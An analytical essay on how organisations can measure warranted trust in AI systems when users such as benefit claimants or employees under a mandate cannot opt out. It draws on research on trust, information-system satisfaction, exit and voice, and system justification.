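# Measuring warranted trust in AI when users cannot opt out

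## Trust, reliance and the loss of a way out

Warranted trust in an AI system is trust that a person holds because the system can do what it is supposed to do. Nobody can observe it directly, so organisations infer it from measures such as usage, reported satisfaction and complaint rates. This inference is reasonable when people are free to stop using the system, because their choice to continue is some evidence that it serves them. Welfare claimants, employees required to use a system and people whose alternatives have disappeared often lack that freedom, and then it is unclear what these measures are evidence of.

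In one hypothetical case, a woman claims housing benefit from an agency that uses an AI system to calculate awards. The agency accepts claims only through its online portal, and she gets nothing if she does not file. In another, a software engineer works for a company that requires its engineers to use an AI coding assistant and withholds bonuses from those who don't. The agency can truthfully report that every claimant uses its system, and the company can report that nearly every engineer uses its assistant. These figures show that the rules are working but very little else. The claimant, for example, will file whether she thinks the system is fair, thinks it is cheating her, or has never thought about it.

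An evaluator in this position could keep asking users what they think, discount their answers because these users depend on the system, or check the system's decisions instead. She could also insist that people get a real choice before anyone measures trust. These responses conflict, partly because "trust" can mean several things.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts a system is willing to be vulnerable to it because she expects it to do what it should. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) compare definitions of trust from research on organisations, automation and personal relationships, and find that they share this core. Each involves uncertainty, a risk that the other party will let the person down, and a particular context. For example, a person can trust a medical system for medical advice but not for legal advice.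 Trustworthiness is the system's actual capacity to do what it is supposed to do, whatever anyone believes about it.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or depending on its decision. It often follows trust but does not have to. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 1,156 articles that measured people's trust in AI. It excluded studies that measured only reliance because it treats the two as different constructs, and it explicitly allows for "reliance without trust". The philosopher Annette Baier gives an example in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, people may have no choice but to keep buying there. They still rely on the shop, and its sales might barely change, but suspicion and anxiety have replaced their trust.

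Some writers object that nobody can trust a machine, only rely on it. Duenser and Douglas answer that people rely on the technology and trust, or distrust, whoever supplies it. So if researchers ask the housing claimant in a survey whether she trusts "the system", her answer may be about the software, the agency, or the government that cut the benefit last year.

For a long time, research on automation could do without a clear distinction between trust and use. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of "calibrated" trust to a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, who defined calibration as the relation between how much users rely on a system and how reliable it is. Later work sorted the failures into misuse, where people rely on a system more than is warranted, and disuse, where they neglect a system that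 would have helped. These terms suit a pilot who can switch off the autopilot, but they fit the claimant poorly because she cannot choose disuse, the usual outward sign of distrust. Belief and behaviour diverged even in the 1994 study, where information about the system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### When trust is warranted

The most useful definition of trust for this report is causal. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) starts from the idea that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which it calls a contract. A contract may be explicit or implicit, and it need not be about accuracy. "Do not discriminate by race" and "keep my data private" are both contracts. The paper's definitions are as follows.

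- An AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract.
- A person trusts the model to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this sense and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she perceives no risk, there is no trust.
- Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if it is possible, at least in theory, to change the model's ability to keep the contract and thereby change her trust. Otherwise her trust is unwarranted.

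Jacovi and Miller give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the models she trusts will often perform well. But she would trust the model just as much if its developers made its predictions much worse and left the interface alone, so her trust is unwarranted even while the model works well. Jacovi and Miller accept the slightly odd result that trust in a trustworthy model can be unwarranted and never be betrayed. This also separates their idea of warranted trust from calibration in the loose sense, since a person's trust can match a system's quality by luck.

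Based on this definition, researchers can measure people's trust, change the model's actual trustworthiness (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right), and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

When use is required, the procedure must also vary the pressure to use the system as a separate factor. A polished interface distorts what people believe, whereas a mandate can change what they do without changing their beliefs. Varying pressure separately provides a test for any indicator, meaning anything an organisation measures to infer trustworthiness. An indicator is useful only if it changes when trustworthiness changes and stays the same when only the pressure to use the system changes.

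The agency's usage figure fails on both counts. If a faulty update made the system miscalculate one award in five, claimants would keep filing because they need the money, and the figure would stay at 100 percent. If the agency instead left the system unchanged and reopened its paper route, some claimants would switch, and the figure would drop even though the awards were no less accurate.

The test is hard to run in practice because no agency should sabotage a live benefit system to see whether claimants notice. Evaluators can instead use changes that happen anyway, such as a bad software release, which alters the system's trustworthiness, or the start of a mandate, which alters the pressure to use it. This works only if the two kinds of change happen at different times. If a company launches a much better assistant and makes it compulsory on the same day, it cannot tell which change affected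 its indicators. Few indicators will be completely unaffected by pressure, so evaluators have to compare how strongly each one responds to pressure and to trustworthiness.

An indicator can also pass without measuring trust. Jacovi and Miller point out that an expert who checks a model's accuracy bears no risk from its errors, so the check provides evidence of trustworthiness but does not involve trust. An outcome audit, which compares a sample of decisions with the correct ones, provides the same kind of evidence.

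### Operators, decision subjects and entrenched reliance

People lose the option of refusing in different ways, and what an evaluator can measure depends on which way it was.

The engineer is an operator under required use, since she must work with the system's output or face a penalty. Login counts and active-user rates are therefore worthless as signs of trustworthiness, but many other measures remain useful. Requiring her to open the assistant does not require her to accept its suggestions. She may still decide how often to accept them, how much to rewrite and how long to spend checking, and each of these could vary with the quality of the suggestions. This depends on the details of the mandate. If managers start ranking engineers by the number of suggestions they accept, that number becomes a less reliable indicator too. The employer can also survey its staff about trust. Duenser and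 Douglas note that people may have to use technology at work from developers they distrust, so an engineer who always uses the assistant as required can still report low trust.

The housing claimant is a decision subject, a person about whom the system decides. She may never operate it beyond filling in a form, so there are no acceptance rates or checking times to collect. The available evidence is appeals, complaints, survey answers and abandoned claims. Her contract also differs from the agency's, so a system can keep the agency's contract and break hers. For example, software that processes claims quickly but underpays people may still serve an agency that wants speed. Jacovi and Miller illustrate the difference with credit scoring: the loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it.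 They add in passing that the applicant's side of the analysis applies if applicants can choose whether to use the model, which excludes the claimant because she has no such choice.

The engineer and the claimant also differ in how much they see of the system's quality. Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of warranted trust. One is the system's reasoning, if the person understands it and it matches her idea of sound reasoning. The other is its behaviour, as shown by a track record, test results or the word of an expert. The engineer sees dozens of suggestions a day and can tell whether they run in many cases. The claimant sees one decision, perhaps once a year, and may not know what the right amount was. Even if she is willing to base her opinion on the system's quality, she has very little evidence of it.

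Entrenched reliance is use that no rule requires but that has become too difficult to stop. For example, a hospital might choose to adopt transcription software, let its typists go, and five years later have nobody who could do the work by hand. The usual indicators, such as usage, contract renewals and satisfaction scores, would all be available and would all look voluntary, but their meaning would have changed. In the first year, renewing the contract was a choice between real alternatives. By the fifth, it is closer to the claimant filing her form, and the chart shows no break where this changed. There is also no mandate date to compare before and after, so the part of the test that concerns pressure is hardest to run here. An evaluator would have to estimate separately, for each year, how hard it would be to stop.

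### Exit and voice

The option these people have lost is usually called exit, a term from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways customers or members respond when a firm or organisation disappoints them: they can leave, which is exit, or complain and press for change, which is voice. Usage and renewal figures record exit or its absence, while complaints and appeals record voice. Once people cannot leave, usage and renewal figures barely change, and an evaluator has to rely on complaints and appeals.

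Losing the option of exit may be less of a loss than it looks. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, in its discussion of Hirschman, argues that exit is an ambiguous signal even when it is available, because a firm sees that customers have left but not why. Voice, such as a complaint or an appeal, is rich in information. An abandoned benefit claim is as ambiguous as a lost customer, since the claimant may have found a job, moved in with her sister, or given up on the portal after repeated error messages. An appeal letter usually gives the reason. When people use voice instead of leaving, an organisation also cannot easily shed its most demanding customers, and in a compulsory system they all remain.

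*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later response to Hirschman, predicts that leaders will respond to dissatisfied members when leaving is easy and when it is impossible, but less so in between. If this carries over to AI systems, voice would be less effective under entrenched reliance, where leaving is possible but difficult, than under an outright mandate. That is a large inference, because the prediction concerns leaders who have some reason to care what their members think, and a housing claimant has little influence over the agency's software contractor. Still, the prediction counts against the assumption that removing the way out must also silence complaints.

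### Whether trust without choice is trust at all

On one influential account, the claimant does not trust the system, even if she says in a survey that she does. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) distinguishes trust from confidence in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, a chapter first published in 1988. Both are expectations that may be disappointed. A person has confidence when she does not consider alternatives. On a Sunday walk, for example, she assumes that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit her, because otherwise she would live in permanent uncertainty. She trusts when she chooses one course over another knowing it may go badly, as when she buys a used car or leaves a babysitter alone with her child. After a disappointment, a person who had confidence blames something outside herself, while a person who trusted regrets her own choice.

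Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence depends on whether the person sees herself as having chosen, not on how probable the bad outcome is. So confidence turns into trust when avoiding the relation becomes possible, or seems to. Trust can also turn back into confidence. In Luhmann's example, voters trust politicians while they believe the ballot matters, and have only confidence in them once they stop believing it. The hospital's relation to the transcription software has changed in the same way, from trust to confidence.

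Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence matters for measurement because people respond differently to losing each. When they lose trust, they withdraw, for example by not investing or by putting off seeing the doctor. When they lose confidence in a system they cannot leave, they become dissatisfied and alienated, which may have no immediate effect on the system. Of large modern systems such as the economy and politics, he writes that one "can only feel unhappy and complain about it". In Hirschman's terms, this is voice without exit. If Luhmann is right, evaluators should expect a failing compulsory system to make people unhappy long before their use of it changes.

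Baier rejects the premise that trust needs a choice. She defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will, and her central case is a small child's trust in parents the child did not choose and could not survive without. She argues that philosophers missed this kind of trust because they took contracts between equals as their model. Her account deliberately allows for trust that is conscious but unchosen. She also denies that dependence automatically produces trust, since some believers curse the God they depend on and some infants make futile, suspicious moves against the adults around them. She adds that adults cannot trust at will, so nobody can simply decide to accept the invitation "Trust me!" An employer therefore cannot order an engineer to trust a tool she is required to use. If she does trust it, something other than the requirement must explain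 why, possibly the tool's quality.

That is a good reason not to dismiss the attitudes of people who have no way out, and trust, defined here as a willingness to be vulnerable, does not require that they could have refused. But Baier's description of the child leaves open whether such trust is warranted. The child trusts as long as others encourage her to, and until someone unmistakably betrays her. People who encourage trust may not be trustworthy, and unmistakable betrayal is a high threshold. A benefit system that underpays claimants by a few pounds a week, with a courteous letter each time, may never reach that threshold, so they may go on trusting it.

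## The view that users' judgements still count when use is required

Many researchers in information systems, the field that studies how people and organisations use software, think it is still worth asking users about a system they are required to use, even if a claimant can go on trusting one that underpays her. They argue that an employer or a government can compel people to use a system but cannot compel them to find it useful or to be satisfied with it. They conclude that when usage figures stop being informative, an evaluator should ask users for their judgements instead. Most of the evidence comes from conventional software, such as compulsory accounting and call-centre systems, but an evaluator of a compulsory AI system has to make the same inference.

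### From usage to usefulness

In 1992 William DeLone and Ephraim McLean reviewed how researchers had measured the success of information systems. They sorted the measures into six categories: system quality, information quality, use, user satisfaction, impact on the individual user's work, and impact on the organisation. They attached a condition to one category, use, which they wrote is "only pertinent when such use is voluntary".

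Seddon and Kiew (1996), in *A Partial Test and Development of DeLone and McLean's Model*, proposed measuring usefulness instead of usage. By usefulness they meant how far a person believes that a system improves her performance at work, and they suspected that researchers who counted usage had been trying to measure this. Usage is a fair proxy for usefulness when people are free to stop using the system, but when they aren't, a researcher can still ask them directly how useful they find it.

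Seddon and Kiew tested the idea at their own university, which required its departments to use a new accounting system called DAS. A typical user was a fairly senior clerical officer who spent four or five hours a week on it. The 104 users in the analysis rated the system's ease of use (a proxy for system quality), the quality of its information, its usefulness, its importance to them and their overall satisfaction. They also said whether they agreed with the statement "If DAS were not mandatory, I would still use it".

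Usefulness ratings correlated at 0.70 with agreement with that statement, but at only 0.30 with the share of the working week that people spent on the system. Users' written comments made clear that their departments' needs determined how much they used it. So the usefulness score seemed to measure roughly what usage would have measured if people had been free to choose. Together, system quality, information quality and usefulness explained about 75 percent of the variance in satisfaction. Information quality mattered most, with a standardised coefficient of 0.45. A user who rated the information one standard deviation higher than a colleague did, and everything else the same, tended to be 0.45 standard deviations more satisfied.

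Mandatory use also did not stop these users from giving the system low ratings. Their average rating for usefulness was 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint, and individual answers covered the whole scale. Average satisfaction was 4.7, compared with 5.6 in an earlier survey that put the same questions to users of commercial ledger software. Seddon and Kiew had chosen the system partly because they knew its introduction had gone badly, so the low scores matched what they already knew.

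### Satisfaction, intention and pressure

In 2005, Iivari tested DeLone and McLean's original model on a mandatory system at the city council of Oulu, in Finland. Users' satisfaction strongly predicted the impact they said the system had on their work, but how much they used it had no significant effect. This suggests that satisfaction was a better indicator than usage.

A study of another public organisation had a different result. In *An Empirical Test of DeLone and McLean's Information System Success Model*, Tona, Carlsson and Eom (2012) surveyed potential users of a system for analysing the organisation's data and found that usage and satisfaction both strongly affected individual impact. The word "potential" suggests that people there had some choice. If so, the two results together are what we would expect from DeLone and McLean's condition. But two studies can't settle this, and *Information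 System Success*, which tests a broader model of how such measures are related, describes earlier results in the field as often inconsistent.

When people are required to use a system, asking whether they are satisfied with it is more informative than asking whether they intend to keep using it. Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, studied a bank that required its employees to use a new technology. Employees' attitudes towards using the technology were unrelated to their intentions to use it, contrary to the standard models of technology acceptance, which assume that people who like a tool will intend to use it. Brown and colleagues suggested that intentions may have more to do with rewards and punishments than with beliefs about the technology, and they recommended studying satisfaction instead. The engineer with a compulsory coding assistant would presumably also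 say that she intends to use it next month, since her bonus depends on it.

Satisfaction may also reflect pressure. In *A Model for Mandatory Use of Software Technologies*, Koh, Prybutok and colleagues (2010) propose that three beliefs drive users' satisfaction with compulsory software: that it helps them do their jobs, that it takes little effort, and that people who matter to them think they should use it. The first two concern the software, but the third is close to a measure of social pressure, which should not affect a good indicator.

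Wibowo (2017), in *Study of User Acceptance and Satisfaction of a Mandatory Government-Regulated Information System*, found the same pattern among 65 operators of a compulsory national schools database in Indonesia. Social influence had a standardised coefficient of 0.22, not far below the 0.27 for the belief that the system improved performance.

In Hong Kong, by contrast, social influence had no effect on satisfaction. Chan, Thong and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Citizen Satisfaction with Mandatory Adoption of an E-Government Technology*, surveyed 1,179 citizens before they received a compulsory smart identity card and again four months after they collected it. The coefficient was 0.02. Chan and colleagues suggest that social pressure may not have had time to develop, because the card was new. Another possible reason is that they asked about the respondent's social circle, who cannot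 penalise anyone for disliking an identity card. A manager can penalise an employee, so social influence may affect satisfaction only in workplaces. If so, an employer who campaigns for an AI assistant could raise its satisfaction score without improving the assistant.

### The same people answer every question

In most of these studies, the same people supply both the predictor and the outcome. Someone who tends to agree with survey statements, or who is having a good week, may rate information quality, usefulness and satisfaction all highly. The answers will then correlate even if they have little to do with the system. Dependence could have a similar effect if it makes people judge a system more kindly, as the psychological theory of system justification predicts.

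Overlapping questions make this worse. The accounting survey measured information quality partly by whether the content met the user's needs, and satisfaction partly by how adequately the system met the information needs of the user's area of responsibility. These are nearly the same question, so part of the 75 percent comes from users answering it twice. The figure is also far from typical. Alkraiji (2020), in *An examination of citizen satisfaction with mandatory e-government services*, surveyed 780 students about the compulsory online service through which they had applied to Saudi universities. One model explained 28 percent of the variance in their satisfaction and another 21 percent. A high percentage alone is therefore weak evidence that users' answers reflect the quality of the system.

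Researchers can estimate how much of a correlation comes from shared bias. Chan and colleagues took the smallest positive correlation among the concepts they had measured at the same time, 0.27, and assumed that all of it was bias. The usual correction turns an observed correlation r into (r − b) / (1 − b), where b is the estimated bias. After this correction, all but one of their significant results remained significant. If the accounting survey had the same amount of bias, its correlation between usefulness and satisfaction would fall from 0.71 to about 0.61. Bias of that size would exaggerate the relationship but could not have produced it alone. The correction works only if bias affects every pair of answers equally. It would not account for a user whose general dislike of the software lowers her usefulness and satisfaction ratings in particular.

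A better solution is to have someone else measure the outcome. Hsieh, Rai and colleagues (2012) did this in *Impact of User Satisfaction with Mandated CRM Use on Employee Service Quality*, at a call centre of China's largest mobile phone company. Employees had to use a customer relationship management system, which holds customers' records and product information. In April 2007 they rated their satisfaction with using it. Five months later, the company's quality-assurance staff reviewed random samples of recorded calls and scored each employee's service.

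Among the 163 employees with complete data, those who were more satisfied with the system later gave better service. The standardised coefficient was 0.21 after Hsieh and colleagues controlled for employees' knowledge exam scores and supervisors' ratings of their dedication. Shared survey bias cannot easily explain this association, because the employees did not score their own calls.

The effect was small, though. The simple correlation between satisfaction and service quality was 0.19, and adding satisfaction to the model raised the explained variance by about four percentage points. Satisfaction had almost no correlation (0.02) with the ratings customers gave after their calls. Those ratings averaged 9.6 out of 10, which left little variation to predict, but the quality-assurance scores still correlated with them at 0.48. An employer could use such a survey to learn something about a system's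 effects across a large workforce, but not to predict how well one employee serves customers from her satisfaction.

A more basic limitation of both the accounting study and the call-centre study is that everyone in each study used the same system. Seddon and Kiew left out questions about technical quality for this reason. The differences they found were between people, since the system's actual quality never varied. Warranted trust has to respond to changes in trustworthiness, so a study in which trustworthiness stays constant cannot show whether users' judgements would follow it. It can show that the judgements are consistent with each other and, in the call centre, that they predict something about the work.

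### Important tasks and useful systems

Seddon and Kiew also found that users' ratings of usefulness depended heavily on how important the system was to them. The standardised coefficient was 0.43 for importance, 0.34 for system quality and 0.23 for information quality. They concluded that people see a system as more useful when its tasks are more important, regardless of its quality, and that researchers must control for importance whenever they measure usefulness.

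Some of this effect may come from the wording. The questions on importance asked whether the accounting system was "essential" or "needed" in the respondent's job, and someone who finds a system useful may call it needed for that reason. Under a mandate, a clerk might also call the system "needed" only because her department allows no other way of keeping its accounts. The importance score could then partly reflect the pressure to use the system, which the usefulness measure was supposed to avoid.

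The problem is likely to be severe for benefit systems, because a claimant's home may depend on the task that a housing benefit portal performs. Suppose the same council also runs a portal for parking permits, and users rate the benefit portal at 5.5 for usefulness and the parking portal at 4.8. The council can't conclude that the benefit portal is better built or more accurate, as the difference may only show that people care more about their rent than about parking. Usefulness is also too low a standard. Seddon and Kiew argue that a tool counts as useful if it brings any benefit in performing a task, and that its costs matter much less. For a claimant with no other way to apply, a portal that underpays her by ten pounds a week is still extremely useful compared with getting nothing.

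Satisfaction is less exposed to this effect. Once Seddon and Kiew had accounted for usefulness and the two kinds of quality, importance had no significant direct effect on satisfaction. It still had an indirect effect, because importance raised usefulness (0.43) and usefulness raised satisfaction (0.29). The product of these coefficients is about 0.12, less than a third of the effect of importance on usefulness. Seddon and Kiew suggest that the direct effect might be absent because people who need a system more may be more satisfied when it works but more dissatisfied when it fails them, and the two tendencies can cancel out. High stakes could therefore make a claimant more critical of a portal whose failures she notices.

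Questions about specific qualities are probably safer still. Importance correlated at 0.62 with usefulness but at only 0.32 with information quality. An agency should therefore ask claimants whether the letter stated their income correctly, or whether the payment arrived on the promised date, before it asks how useful they find the service. Claimants can check the income in the letter against their payslips, however badly they need the money.

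### Faults that users notice

Defenders of user surveys can reply that users often notice faults that an outside tester would miss. Hsieh and colleagues describe the call centre of an Australian telecommunications company that had trouble introducing customer management software made by Siebel. Employees complained that the system did not support their work, and a Facebook group called "I Hate Siebel" attracted more than 3,000 members, both employees and customers, from this company and others. Customer dissatisfaction at the call centre also rose sharply. A tester might have confirmed that each function worked without discovering that employees couldn't use them together while an angry customer waited on the line.

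This reply also helps answer the objection that everyone in these studies used the same system. The same software can serve one person well and another badly because their work differs. An accounting system might suit a department with one budget but fail one with forty research grants. A benefit calculator might be accurate for people with steady wages but wrong for those whose hours change every week. In both cases, differences between users' ratings would be evidence of where the system fails.

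The call-centre study offers some support for this. Satisfaction with the system made more difference to service quality among employees who scored low in the knowledge exam than among those who scored high. Hsieh and colleagues explain that knowledgeable employees can work around a system's defects, for example by contacting another department directly when the software fails to activate a service. Less knowledgeable employees depend more on what the system gives them. The pattern is easier to explain if satisfaction partly reflects how well the system met each person's needs. If it reflected only a cheerful temperament, there would be no obvious reason for it to matter less among employees who knew more.

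Users can reliably report slow screens, missing records and suggestions that plainly fail. They are less reliable about effects they can't observe directly, and they can even misjudge their own speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it compared how fast software developers felt they worked with how fast they actually worked.

A survey of users can also miss the people whom a system affects most. Wibowo surveyed the operators who entered data into the Indonesian schools database, and their answers explained 70 percent of the variance in their satisfaction. The survey did not include teachers as such, although their professional certification depended on the same data. Earlier research cited by Wibowo had found that many teachers failed to obtain certification because of discrepancies in the database. An operator could reasonably be satisfied with a database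 that made her work quicker, even if an error in it prevented a teacher from being certified. Similarly, a high score from caseworkers would be weak evidence that a benefit system treats claimants correctly.

### Comparing versions under constant pressure

Many of these problems affect the level of a score more than they affect changes in it. As a rough model, suppose that a person's rating is the sum of several parts:

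rating = a × (quality she can notice) + b × (pressure) + c × (importance of the task) + her usual leaning + chance

An agency that sees an average rating of 5.2 cannot tell how much of it comes from the quality people noticed in the software. But suppose the agency replaces the software and asks the same people again, while the rules, the size of the benefit and the penalties for not using the portal stay the same. Subtracting the old rating from the new one cancels the effects of pressure, importance and personal leaning. The difference reflects the change in quality that people noticed, plus chance, which averages out over many respondents.

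This is why a comparison between versions is sounder than an absolute score. It is also sounder than a comparison between organisations, such as that of the university's accounting system with commercial ledger software. Those two groups of users had different software, but they probably also differed in their tasks and in how free they were to refuse the software.

The housing agency could run such a comparison without sabotaging anything. It could introduce a new release in half of its offices, chosen at random, and survey claimants in every office before and after. Claimants in both groups would need the money equally and have equally little choice about using the portal. If satisfaction fell by half a point in the offices with the new release and stayed the same elsewhere, the agency would have good reason to suspect the release. It should repeat the survey after a few months, because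 people often dislike a new interface until they learn it.

The subtraction works less well if pressure changes how people use the scale. Claimants who fear that criticism could cost them their benefit may all answer 6 or 7 whatever they think. A change in quality would then move the average only slightly, so an unchanged score would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. A clear fall would still be strong evidence of a problem, since people would have reported it despite their fear.

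The method also requires a period in which the pressure to use the system stays constant. This is realistic for a benefit portal over a few months, or for a coding assistant between two updates under the same mandate. For the hospital that let its typists go, it is realistic only over short periods, so the hospital would learn more from comparing two versions of its transcription software in the same spring than from comparing satisfaction scores five years apart.

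## The view that dependence distorts what people say

Comparing two versions of a system under the same mandate works well if pressure adds a constant amount to everyone's rating. Sceptics of user surveys doubt that it does, arguing that people who cannot leave a system may come to see it differently or may hide their opinion of it, and that the size and direction of the resulting error depend on the circumstances. They would therefore consider the housing claimant's survey answers no freer than her decision to file.

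Much of the evidence comes from psychology experiments about governments, laws and universities. These experiments show how dependence can affect people's judgement, but applying them to a benefit portal or a coding assistant requires a further inference.

### Making peace with a system

System justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that people are motivated to see the social system they live in as legitimate. Being critical of something you depend on is uncomfortable, and people can relieve the discomfort by thinking better of it, a process psychologists call rationalisation.

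*Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) tested whether people defend a system more when they think it is hard to leave. In one of its three experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *People Who Cannot Escape a System*, half of 28 Canadian women read that leaving Canada would become easier over the next few years, and half read that it would become harder. All then read about inequality between men and women in Canada, including a 20 percent gap in starting salaries. The women told that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the inequality on a systemic problem with their country.

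Both groups had read the same figures but placed the blame differently. A housing claimant who reacted this way might notice that her award was too low and conclude that she had filled in the form badly. The experiment had only 14 women in each group, so it was likely to detect an effect only if it was very large, about 1.1 standard deviations. Another of the three experiments found the same pattern in how people defended their university.

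Van der Toorn's *The Legitimation of Inequality* summarises five studies she published with Tom Tyler and John Jost in 2011. They examined outcome dependence, where an authority controls something a person needs. In two surveys and a panel study, people who depended more on an authority saw it as more legitimate, on measures that included trust. Two experiments then varied dependence and found the same effect. Participants in the high-dependence condition also judged their outcomes more favourable, though both groups received identical outcomes. If this carried over to housing benefit, two claimants with the same award might rate it differently because one had savings and the other did not.

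*A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar finding from workplaces. In a representative sample of US employees, those who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor as more legitimate. This correlation could also arise because people who respect their supervisor stay longer and build their finances around the job.

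Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, proposed that people who feel they do not understand an issue feel dependent on the government to handle it. This leads them to trust the government more, and then to avoid information that could undermine that trust. In the first of five studies, 48 undergraduates read about two experimental energy technologies, either in plain language or in technical jargon, and then rated how much they trusted Canadian government agencies to manage them. Students who read the jargon rated their trust at 6.31 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.39 for the others, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. The effect was the same size in a study about a biofuel with 46 students, and 0.75 standard deviations in a study where 58 Canadian adults read about the economy during the recession.

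The government agencies were the same in both conditions, so the jargon alone raised trust in them. If this result holds for AI systems, an agency could raise its trust score by explaining its benefit algorithm in language that claimants cannot understand.

The last step in the chain would also reduce how much claimants know. In early 2011, Shepherd and Kay asked 197 Americans how much they wanted to read various news articles about the economy. Among those who had first read a simple explanation of the economy, the people hit hardest by the recession were the most willing to read articles with negative headlines. That relationship disappeared among those who had first read a complex explanation. The complex explanation did not make the hardest-hit people less willing to read articles with positive headlines. A claimant who behaved like this might never compare her award letter with her payslips,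 and her high opinion of the system would then be based on very little information.

However, Shepherd and Kay varied the complexity of the text and only measured how dependent people felt. Jargon might instead raise trust because readers conclude that a difficult subject is best left to specialists. The effects on trust in the first two studies were also only just statistically significant, with p-values between about 0.04 and 0.05.

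### Contrary results and failed replications

Several later and larger tests produced evidence against the theory. In *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019) gave 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia a story about a flood in their region. In the high-dependence version, the flood had damaged the family's house and left them short of food and other essentials. In the low-dependence version, the family had lost only a car they used at weekends. The students then rated the legitimacy of the government distributing aid.

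Dependence lowered the ratings from 3.97 to 3.74 on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect was small, about 0.18 standard deviations, but in the opposite direction to the one system justification theory predicts. Dependence significantly lowered ratings in three of the countries and had no significant effect in France or Poland. It had an effect only when the government gave the respondent's family no help.

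The dependent family in the experiment had also lost more, so the students may have been reacting to the loss. Mazepus and van Leeuwen acknowledge that imagining you need the government is different from needing it every month. But they also varied whether the government distributed aid fairly, and this changed the average rating by 0.90 points, nearly four times as much as dependence did. That supports the defenders of user surveys, because it suggests that people's answers can depend much more on how an authority behaves than on how much they need it.

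Mark Brandt reached a similar conclusion about social status in 2013. Using large surveys from the United States and many other countries, he tested the claim that disadvantaged people see the system as more legitimate. The average effect was usually close to zero or the reverse of the prediction. FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts lists his study as a failed replication in its entry on *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*. But Mazepus and van Leeuwen point out that Brandt measured characteristics such as income and education, which are not the same as dependence on a particular authority.

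Researchers have also failed to replicate two related findings. According to FORRT's entry on *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, Kakimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of threatening people's faith in their society and found none in either of two experiments in Japan. An experiment in *When Your World Must Be Defended* tested whether the wish to defend one's country affects the choice between a national and an international T-shirt. FORRT's entry on that paper lists a replication with 497 people that found no sign of the predicted effect.

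Neither of these repeats the emigration experiment, so they don't show whether people defend a system more when they can't leave it. Evaluators have good reason to check for rationalisation, but both make it unwise to assume that it creates an upward bias.

### Resisting a rule that might change

People can also resent a restriction and value the lost freedom more, which psychologists call reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and resist it when they still have some chance of avoiding it.

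They first tested this on 76 undergraduates, who all read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and another that it would do so only if a majority of officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Compared with a control group, frequent drivers were more favourable to the change if they thought it was certain (standardised coefficient 0.41) and less favourable if they thought it was merely likely (−0.40). Students who seldom drove showed neither reaction.

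The second experiment involved 258 US residents and a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that the ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than the control group said it did. Those who read that there was even a small chance that officials would vote it down said it mattered more. To check whether participants had simply taken certainty as a sign that the ban was a good idea, Laurin and colleagues told half of them that the ban would apply in India. This half read the same information about the ban's chances, but it made no significant difference to their attitudes.

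Suppose a tenants' group asks a court to make the housing agency accept paper claims again. Claimants who had thought the portal was permanent now have some hope of avoiding it. Their ratings of the portal could fall during the court case and recover if the group loses, even though the software has not changed. This prediction is speculative, because the participants in these experiments rated a rule or a freedom, not the quality of a product, and did so minutes after reading about it. If the prediction is right, evaluators who compare two versions of a system need to hold constant both the mandate and how permanent users believe it is.

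Resentment might also build up over years. Ojiako, Chipulu and colleagues (2012), in *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology*, surveyed stockbrokers on the floor of the Nigerian Stock Exchange twice over four years. The brokers had to use the exchange's technology, and their view of it grew more negative. A simple version of rationalisation would predict the opposite, because people should come to accept a system that is clearly permanent.

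Reactance is only one possible explanation for the falling ratings. The brokers may have discovered faults they had missed at first, or the technology may have aged while their needs grew. In either case the lower ratings would be accurate, and an evaluator who dismissed them as resentment would ignore a real warning. To tell these explanations apart, she would need an independent measure of the system's quality in both years.

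### Resignation and quiet trust

Some people object to a system without resisting it, and no longer expect their objection to change anything. In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation*, Nora Draper and Joseph Turow (2019) describe this attitude among people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage it, for example with privacy policies full of jargon.

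Their argument builds on a survey of 1,506 US adults that Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper published in 2015. In response to separate questions, about 58 percent agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little control. A company that looked only at usage would have counted many of these people as content with the exchange. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) makes the related philosophical argument that a person who complies with an AI system, or fails to appeal, can appear to have made a meaningful choice when she may have drifted into the outcome.

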